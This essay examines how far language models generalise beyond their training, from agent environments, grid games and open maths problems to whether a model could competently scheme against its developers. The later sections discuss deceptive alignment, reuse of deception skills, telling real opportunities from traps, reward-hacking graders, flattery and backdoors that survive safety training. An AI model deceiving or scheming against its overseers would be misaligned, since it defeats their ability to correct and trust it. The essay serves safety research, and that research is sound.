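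Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so Liu and colleagues changed one of the properties directly. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to the descriptions, such as the colour of a wall. This improved the combined score in other environments in all six comparisons, by 5.7% to 42.5%. For example, the agent trained on WebShop scored 25.8% in ALFWorld instead of 17.0%. But in 14 of the 15 individual tests, the agent still scored below its starting point, so the change mostly made the losses smaller. The added details also gave the agent more text but no more useful information, so the result is better evidence that practice at ignoring distractions helps than that rich environments help in general.

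### Missing skill or unfamiliar interface

A model may score low in a new environment because it lacks a skill the task requires, or because it has the skill but can't use it through the environment's interface. The interface covers how the environment describes a situation, which actions it accepts and what form an answer must take. Changing only the interface can show which is the cause, as replacing glitch tokens with familiar ones did.

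The 18-point drop on WebShop after training on BabyAI seems to come from a difference between the two interfaces. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list. Adding a similar list to WebShop would test this. The explanation can't be complete, though, because the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training.

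Interface problems may also have affected Hu and colleagues' averages. One of the three models with very large losses was Fino1-8B, which its developers had trained on finance. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, its score fell from 3.26% before that training to 1.28% after. Random guessing would score about a third, so the most likely explanation for both scores is that the two versions rarely gave an answer in a form the scoring accepted.

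Other failures look more like a missing skill. When the agent trained on ALFWorld had to answer a question with a search engine, it issued valid searches but kept repeating nearly the same one. The agent trained on SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its searches more specific until it succeeded.

Written reasoning seems to help a model adapt. Liu and colleagues trained one agent on ALFWorld without reasoning and another with it. The first gained 51 points on ALFWorld and the second gained 61, but on WebShop the first scored 1.0% and the second 30.5%. Without reasoning, an agent goes straight from a familiar description to a familiar action, which helps little when both change.

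### New games

All of these models are far smaller than frontier models. The best-known test of whether frontier models can learn something new is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games on a grid. Players get no instructions and must work out what each action does and how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game, and the test compares how many actions a model and a person need.

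Results on these games depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise long conversations. With both features switched on, the same model scored 38.3%.

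The games and the model's weights had not changed, which means that much of the original failure did not come from an inability to work out the rules. Unfamiliarity was not the only cause either, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also struggle.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did far better with both kinds of harness. On games that ARC Prize does not publish, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

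TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. This is still a very large improvement, and a different interface can't explain it because both scores came from the same one.

Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. It kept track of each game in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were, how they behaved and which moves to make next. Pre-training had surely exercised the skills behind this, such as writing code and describing positions with coordinates, but Astra applied them to rules it had to discover.

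It's less clear how new this kind of task was to the model. Anyone can play 25 of the games online, and a developer could build thousands more like them. Developers have an obvious incentive to do well, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that four leading developers, including OpenAI, reported ARC-AGI results when they released models in 2025. If Astra had been trained on similar games, every test game would still be new to it, but working out the rules of a small grid game would be an exercised behaviour.

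ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so doing well on them is only weak evidence of how well a model would do an office job, where both can change without notice.

### New mathematics

Unsolved maths problems give better protection against memorised answers, because they have no known answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

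Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Those attempts and the official run cost over $220,000 in total.

People and AI systems have since solved more of these problems, bringing the total to 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to the test's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. No model Epoch AI had tested had a stated knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, and nobody had solved any of the problems by then, so Astra could not have recalled its answers.

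The models could have learned the methods from existing work, since they could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and had presumably been trained on many more. A solution may still combine known techniques in a way that nobody had tried. Quanta Magazine reports that one solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques soon solved other important problems. Mathematicians make discoveries this way too, so using known methods doesn't make the results less impressive.

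Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to practise by reinforcement learning, because a program can check an answer or a Lean proof. Solving an open problem therefore shows that a model can go beyond its training examples in a subject it has probably practised a great deal, but not that the same practice would make it good at negotiating a contract.

The failures are also hard to interpret. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it, so a model might find the right idea and still score nothing. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. One attempt is also a small sample. Astra solved one of the five problems in all six of its attempts, but solved two of the others only once in three attempts, at a cost above the official $300 limit.

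### Why it is hard to verify that a model never practised a task

To measure transfer, researchers need to know what a model was trained on. Developers of frontier models publish little about their training text and even less about the environments they use for reinforcement learning. A high score on an unusual task could therefore come from broad transfer, from training on that task, or from training on something similar.

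Hu and colleagues chose models with disclosed training data for this reason, but the disclosure covered the problems used in reinforcement learning. The underlying models were Llama and Qwen models, whose developers have not released their full pre-training text. An "unseen" domain in that study is therefore one that was left out of the last stage of training.

A task's release date only partly shows whether the task is new to a model. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model's training text can't have included guides to the finished game, but it may have included a great deal about the original Slay the Spire. The cutoff also applies only to text, so we can't tell from it which games the developers used for practice.

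Keeping test questions secret has a similar limit. It prevents a developer from training on those exact questions, but the developer can still write and train on many similar ones. This need not be dishonest, because building training tasks that resemble useful work is an ordinary way to improve a model.

Full disclosure would remove much of the uncertainty, but people would still have to decide which tasks count as the same (for example, whether sums of different lengths do).

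### The dispute over uneven skill

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pre-training. The first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of text and generalised poorly, while its successor learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. Amodei expects generalisation to improve in the same way as developers extend reinforcement learning from maths contests to programming and then to many other tasks. On this view, training in many environments produces a skill that reaches beyond them, so developers don't need a separate environment for every job.

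Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in an interview with Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He said that another student, who practises for 100 hours and does almost as well, is likely to have the better career. Sutskever also suggested that developers choose training environments with public tests in mind, which would explain why models can do well on hard tests and still make elementary mistakes.

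In a December 2025 essay, Patel drew a similar conclusion from developers' spending on environments that teach models to use particular office software. People don't need special training for every small part of a job, so he took this spending as a sign that models still lack the human ability to learn at work.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with Patel that coding models kept misinterpreting an unusual program he was writing, as if it followed the standard approach. Later that year, he wrote that models' skills were jagged, with peaks around tasks whose answers a program can check.

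Newer models are still uneven, but how uneven they look depends on what one compares. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's maths index. It scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Those are modest differences between two subjects on which developers train models heavily.

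The contrast may be greater in work that is hard to score. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He also says it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one writer's impression, but it is what we would expect if skill grew fastest on tasks that training can score.

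### What would separate the two views

Studies of narrow training can't settle this dispute. When an agent trained in one environment gains only 3 points elsewhere, that supports Sutskever's view, but Amodei's comparison with the first GPT model also predicts poor transfer from narrow training. Sutskever and Amodei disagree about what happens as training becomes broader.

One could test this by training copies of the same model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment, then comparing them on kinds that none of the copies had practised. If Amodei is right, scores should keep rising with the number of kinds, even on tasks that resemble nothing in training. If Sutskever and Karpathy are right, scores should rise mainly on tasks that closely resemble those added to training.

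Xi and colleagues ran a very small version of this experiment by training agents in two environments and testing them in the other three. TextCraft scores rose by 10 to 16 points when training covered WebShop and one other environment, compared with 7 points for WebShop alone. But an agent trained on TextCraft and then BabyAI scored 23.0% on WebShop, down from 38.3% after TextCraft alone. Two environments are too few to test Amodei's claim, though the drop on WebShop shows that adding variety doesn't always help.

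It would also help to compare how much experience people and models need to learn something new. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models don't always need more than people do, at least in short games with fixed rules. A harder test would put a model and a new employee in the same unfamiliar job for several weeks and track how quickly each stopped repeating mistakes.

Spending on specialised training is weaker evidence. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the new Astra to follow the templates professionals use for slides, spreadsheets and documents. That fits Patel's argument, but practice can also make a model, like a person, faster and more reliable at a task it could already do. It would be more telling if models became good at a profession's work before anyone had built training environments for it.

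Developers could get a clearer answer by repeating a model's reinforcement learning without any tasks of one kind, such as games or legal work. Any skill the new model had at those tasks would have to come from pre-training or from practice on other tasks. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a frontier model because they lack its training data and the computing power to retrain it.

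## Whether a model can be good at conduct its training never produced

Models can apply trained skills to new games and mathematical problems, so they may also be able to apply them to harmful conduct that never occurred in training. Safety researchers worry in particular about a model that behaves well in training because it plans to act against its developers later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls such a model a schemer if it aims to gain power for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed model would be a schemer if it were trained with standard methods, somewhat more capable than people, and aware of its own situation.

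That estimate is about what the model would try to do. It might still do it badly, and there is a simple argument that it would:

1. Skilled conduct needs machinery that training has built.
2. Training builds machinery only by exercising it.
3. Training never exercises the harmful conduct.
4. So the model would be bad at the harmful conduct.

"Machinery" here means whatever weights and circuits in the network do a particular job.

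The second premise is about machinery and the third is about conduct, so the conclusion doesn't follow unless the harmful conduct depends on machinery that no other conduct uses. Baum and colleagues made a similar assumption about separate parameters, and it was false even in the one-weight model.

The first premise is the most secure. If a task takes 20 steps and only one of ten options is right at each step, a model choosing at random completes it on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. Even the network that learned to recognise digits without seeing any got its skill from training on another network's outputs.

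But some harmful conduct needs little skill. An agent with permission to delete a company's files can do so with one command. A low success rate can also be enough if the model gets many attempts. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 95%. The argument is therefore most reassuring about difficult conduct where people would notice the first failure and stop the model.

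The second premise is also nearly right, because a weight that never affects the loss gets no gradient. But it rules out little, since an ordinary language model uses most of its weights to process every text. The dispute is mainly about the third premise and the unstated assumption.

### Skills trained for other purposes

The best case for the third premise is that developers score a model's conduct in training and penalise the harm they notice. The post *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* adds that pretending to have one character while having another takes more work than having the first. While the pretence is imperfect, it causes errors, and SGD weakens the parts of the network responsible. According to the post, a hidden character that never earns any credit should fade, and other skills should take over its weights. On this view, SGD couldn't develop a behaviour that appears only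 after release.

However, the same post argues that a model doesn't have to develop deceit from nothing. Deceiving someone for a long time requires telling plausible lies, understanding what the other person believes, and keeping a false account consistent. Pre-training text contains many millions of examples of people doing this. If fine-tuning goes wrong and produces a deceitful model, the model is much more likely, according to the post, to have reused these skills than to have reinvented them.

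Suppose a thief in a story tells the owner of a ring that he never entered the house. To predict his next words, a model has to keep track of where the ring is, what the owner believes and what the thief wants her to believe. If the model raises the probability of the right next word from 1% to 20%, the loss on that word falls from 4.6 to 1.6, so training has scored the model on producing a consistent lie. Training has exercised writing a liar's lines but not lying to the model's own developers, so whether it has exercised "deceiving people" depends on how we describe the behaviour, as with the sums in the addition example.

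When a model is pre-trained on a dialogue between a thief and an owner, the owner's reply is already in the text, whatever the model predicted the thief would say. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is 1 Likely by Default*, points out that the model's prediction for one token isn't used in calculating or scoring the next, so pre-training gives a model no practice at recovering when someone doubts its story.

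Reinforcement learning can give such practice, because the model's own actions affect what happens next. It can also reward mild deceit if the scoring is imperfect. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* gives the example of hurried raters who score flattering answers slightly higher. GRPO can magnify this small difference. If four flattering answers score 0.81 and four plain ones score 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 1 and 0. In practice, other differences between the answers would add noise and weaken the effect.

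Deceit is only part of what a schemer would need. Ordinary training also exercises most of the other parts.

| Part of the conduct | Ordinary training that exercises it | What training may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning many steps ahead | Programming and agent tasks | Plans that continue after the task ends |
| Writing software | Programming tasks with automatic tests | Little |
| Persuading people | Arguments in text and conversations that people rate | Persuading someone who suspects the model |
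| Keeping a false account consistent | Fiction and role-play | Listeners who can check the facts |
| Understanding how training works | Text about machine learning | Details of the model's own training |
| Judging whether an opportunity is real | Very little | Feedback on those judgements |

The fifth row comes from *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, which points out that a model has to learn something about SGD to predict text about it. The post also argues that SGD favours deceptive models. Suppose a model's goal leads to the same actions as the intended goal in 99% of training cases. Only the other 1% push the model towards the intended goal, so its goal improves slowly, for the same reason that models learn rare cases slowly. Meanwhile the model keeps learning about the world, and may understand its own training before its goal is right. It could then do well in every case while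 keeping the wrong goal.

This argument depends on the model caring about what happens after training. A commenter on the post objects that models don't start out with long-term goals and that training gives them no incentive to develop any. Wheaton adds that gradient descent should push against a slightly longer-term goal, because it would compete with immediate reward while still being too short-term to make deception worthwhile. These objections are strongest for pre-training. In a long agent task, reinforcement learning does reward accepting a loss now for a gain later, though only within the task. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* replies that a goal without a time limit may be simpler to learn than one that ends with the task. The CoinRun experiments show that training can leave a model's goal undetermined, but they don't show that models tend to learn goals without time limits.

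If a model became a schemer during training, the third premise would be partly false for another reason. The model would behave well because of its plan, so training would exercise the planning and the pretence every time it scored that behaviour. It would leave only the final step, acting against the developers, unexercised.

But the planning would also take effort that the model could have spent on its task. Carlsmith thinks this extra effort could put schemers at a real disadvantage during training. Developers might increase the disadvantage by giving models less time, or by making them rely on written reasoning that people can read. Models often fail to combine facts without writing down the intermediate steps, so relying on readable reasoning could make a complicated hidden plan harder to carry out.

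### What a model reads about AI

Pre-training text also contains a lot about AI systems, including stories in which they turn against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how models behave. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems acted badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

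The models then answered 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one acceptable action and one harmful one. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had written thousands of documents about similar situations. They wrote none for the rest, to test whether the documents would also affect behavior in situations they didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any fine-tuning.

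| Pre-training text | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the ordinary model had only a weak overall preference for the acceptable one. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI strongly preferred the acceptable action, even on questions that had no related documents. The documents about harmful AI had a much smaller effect, and only on the questions they were written for. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

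The questions measure which action a model chooses, and Tice and colleagues point out that they don't measure whether it could carry the action out. A tendency and a skill can change in opposite directions. Many of the documents about well-behaved AI describe a system that considers a harmful action and then rejects it. To predict such a passage, a model has to learn something about the harmful action and why it might be attractive. Training on these documents reduced the tendency to choose harm, but it may also have given the model practice in some of the reasoning behind that choice.

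Removing text about AI doesn't remove the skill of lying either. The filter removed 9.3% of the pre-training documents, but it targeted text about AI and similar non-human characters, so it would have left most stories about human liars.

Emergent misalignment is a similar example of tendency changing separately from skill. Narrow fine-tuning made models more likely to write harmful text that they must already have been able to write.

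### What would still need its own practice

A defender of the four-step argument can concede that the model would have most of the skills in the table and still claim that it would lack an essential one. The best candidate is judging whether an opportunity is real. Suppose a model meets 10,000 situations in which it seems able to act unnoticed, but it could actually do so in only one. If the model recognises the real opportunity 99% of the time and mistakes 1% of the others for real, it will act on about 100 false opportunities for every real one.

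A model could learn from feedback to make fewer such mistakes, but if training never produces the harmful conduct, the model gets no feedback on which of these judgements were right. A more cautious model would make fewer mistakes, but it would have no scores from which to learn how cautious to be. Carlsmith suggests that developers could also make real opportunities harder to tell from traps.

GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games quickly, but it could try a move and see what happened, which a model can't do when its conduct has to work the first time. A model might also practise each part of a task and still fail at the whole, as many models did with two-step questions and chains of string functions.

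Long tasks also require high reliability at each step. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task 37% of the time. Raising the per-step rate to 99.9% brings this to 90%. Reinforcement learning is good at producing this kind of improvement, but only on tasks like those scored in training.

The four-step argument gives a reason to expect weaker performance at conduct with no close counterpart in training, but it doesn't show that a very capable model would perform poorly. Such a model might work out from general knowledge what a less capable model would have to learn by practice, and it might have little trouble recognising real opportunities. Ordinary training may also cover more of the conduct than developers intend. For example, if developers train a model on their tests for harmful conduct, the scores could teach it something about how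 such tests differ from real situations.

### Penalising machinery that training never used

According to the four-step argument, machinery that training never exercised cannot do anything difficult well. In *Training Trace Priors*, Jermyn proposes penalising inactive machinery because of a more worrying inference, that developers have no reason to trust machinery they have never seen at work.

The two views are compatible for crude harm, since an idle weight with a random value can still spoil an output. For skilled harm, it matters how the machinery got there. Jermyn's proposal is about which circuits to prefer among all those that fit the training data. Some of them will contain skilled machinery that was never active, because the data don't exclude it. SGD reaches a model by small steps rather than choosing from that whole set, and it has no gradient to build a complex mechanism that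 stays completely inactive. The machinery would have to be a by-product of something else or have been active earlier in training.

Jermyn's first version of the penalty favoured gates that output 0 and 1 equally often, which would discourage useful specialisation. If a model sees many more cats than dogs, a separate part for recognising dogs will seldom be active, so the penalty will count against it. A better model might then score worse than one that uses the same tangled parts for everything.

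The version Jermyn preferred requires only that every gate has output 1 at least q times and 0 at least q times over the last N training evaluations, where q is much smaller than N. If N is 1,000,000 and q is 100, a dog detector that was active on 500 images meets the requirement. A part that handles a rare emergency and was active 20 times fails it, although it may be one of the most valuable parts of the model. At the same rate, that part would need about 5 million evaluations to be active 100 times. Developers could instead show the model more emergencies in training, which would also help it learn to handle them.

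Jermyn describes q as a safety parameter, because a larger q means that more evidence is needed before trusting a part. If a part has worked without error 100 times, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar inputs is below about 3%. This bound doesn't apply to inputs of a different kind, and it assumes that someone would have noticed an error.

The rule is harder to apply to a neural network than to a circuit. A commenter on the post pointed out that a network starts with random weights, so its units are unlikely to satisfy any particular rule about how often they are active. The penalty could interfere with learning from the first step, long before the model was capable of deceit. An honest model would also have to learn to satisfy the rule, and the penalty would then no longer disadvantage deceptive models in particular. The commenter was mainly criticising the requirement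 of equal activity, which Jermyn also rejected, but Jermyn agreed that a rule can work well for circuits and badly for networks.

Even if every part passed its test, most behaviours would remain untested. Yuan and colleagues' experiment, for example, used 25 string functions. Seven problems with four functions each are enough to test every function at least once, but there are 25⁴, or 390,625, ordered sequences of four functions. After training on problems with two functions, the model could solve some with four, so it may still perform well on an untested sequence.

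The interpreter that Jermyn worried about is the extreme case, because it can run a new program well once each of its operations works. This undermines both inferences. The parts can pass Jermyn's test while a harmful behaviour remains unseen, and the model can perform that behaviour competently even though training never produced it.

### Whether unused behaviour fades

A commenter on *Training Trace Priors* suggested that weight decay might remove hidden machinery anyway, since it shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss. Jermyn replied that the machinery's weights might also contribute to ordinary tasks sometimes, in which case training would keep restoring them.

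Decay can also be too slow to matter. Fine-tuning a language model typically uses a much lower learning rate than the 0.1 in the earlier example. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, 10,000 steps shrink an idle weight by only 1%.

Training on new tasks is usually a greater threat to an old behaviour than disuse. A scheming model could therefore keep the skills its hidden goal would use while the goal itself changes. Developers keep training programming and planning skills, but the goal may get no such support. Carlsmith notes, crediting the objection to Katja Grace, that once a model behaves well for strategic reasons, its behaviour in training no longer depends on exactly what its goal is. Other pressures could then change the goal without affecting the loss. But if nothing disturbs the goal, it could also stay the same.

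In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured how much models forget in practice. They compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 benchmarks, most often before and after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the extra training and incorrectly after it. An average score can hide these losses, because a newly learned fact cancels out a forgotten one.

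Most of the models showed low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses in knowledge and culture. In most comparisons, bigger models forgot less. Some models trained heavily on programming appeared to forget a great deal, partly because they put answers inside computer code or gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. Harmon and colleagues note that their measure can't separate lost knowledge from knowledge that a model no longer produces when asked. That difference matters for harmful skills, because another prompt or a little more training might bring back a skill that only seemed to be gone.

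Lucky guesses can also look like forgetting. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, both before and after training. It scores 70% each time, but 7.5% of its answers change from right to wrong by chance. Harmon and colleagues' correction assumes that lucky guesses before training are unrelated to errors afterwards, so it subtracts only 3 of those 7.5 percentage points. True forgetting may therefore be even lower than they report.

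### Why reinforcement learning may leave old behaviour intact

The training method can also affect how well a model keeps its older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same new tasks, which were maths, science questions and software tool use. They tried dozens of different settings and tested each model on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks of older abilities. When the two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged them considerably. A robot control model showed the same pattern.

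Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt, if the original model gives response y probability π₀(y) and the trained model gives it π(y), the divergence is

KL = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) ÷ π(y))

where the sum runs over all possible responses. It is 0 if the two models agree completely, and it grows when the trained model gives a low probability to responses that used to be likely.

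Suppose the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is even, and the model may name any even digit. At first it gives 60% to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to "9". Training could bring its accuracy to 99% in either of these ways:

| | "4" | "8" | "9" (wrong) | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Keeps the balance between right answers | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 0.43 |
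| Learns to answer "8" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it strengthens correct answers the model already gives. Supervised training can produce the second if the examples happen to use "8" as the label.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran a full version of this digit experiment with a small network that had also learned to recognise clothes. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. In the language models, it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58% in the digit experiment, so the amount a model forgets can be out of proportion to how much its weights change.

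They also tested whether KL divergence was more than a side effect of the training method. Supervised training on the correct labels that would move the small network least led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, a form of reinforcement learning that ignored failed attempts preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own responses, which is also why reinforcement learning can't reward solutions the model never tries.

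Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift on the new task does more damage to old ones, and they didn't test frontier models. Harmon and colleagues found similar amounts of forgetting after supervised training and reinforcement learning, but they compared finished models that differed in their data and starting points as well as their methods. The controlled comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues is therefore better evidence about the method itself, though the advantage of reinforcement learning may be hard to see when other parts of the training vary.

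If these results carry over to harmful skills, reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks is unlikely to erase the harmful skills a model learned in pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning might damage them, but would probably damage useful skills as well.

Most of this evidence concerns knowledge and ability, and *CapTrack* (2026) notes that research on forgetting has seldom looked at wider behaviour. Tice and colleagues provide some evidence about tendencies. They gave all four of their models the same fine-tuning, which included examples of safe behaviour, and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pre-trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action on 34% of the questions with related documents, compared with 9% for the model whose pre-training included text about well-behaved AI. But the model whose pre-training included text about harmful AI now did better than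 the ordinary one, so a tendency from pre-training doesn't always survive in the same form.

A behaviour can also persist if it appears only under conditions that later training doesn't reproduce. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Deceptive Alignment* reports that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger, and that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.
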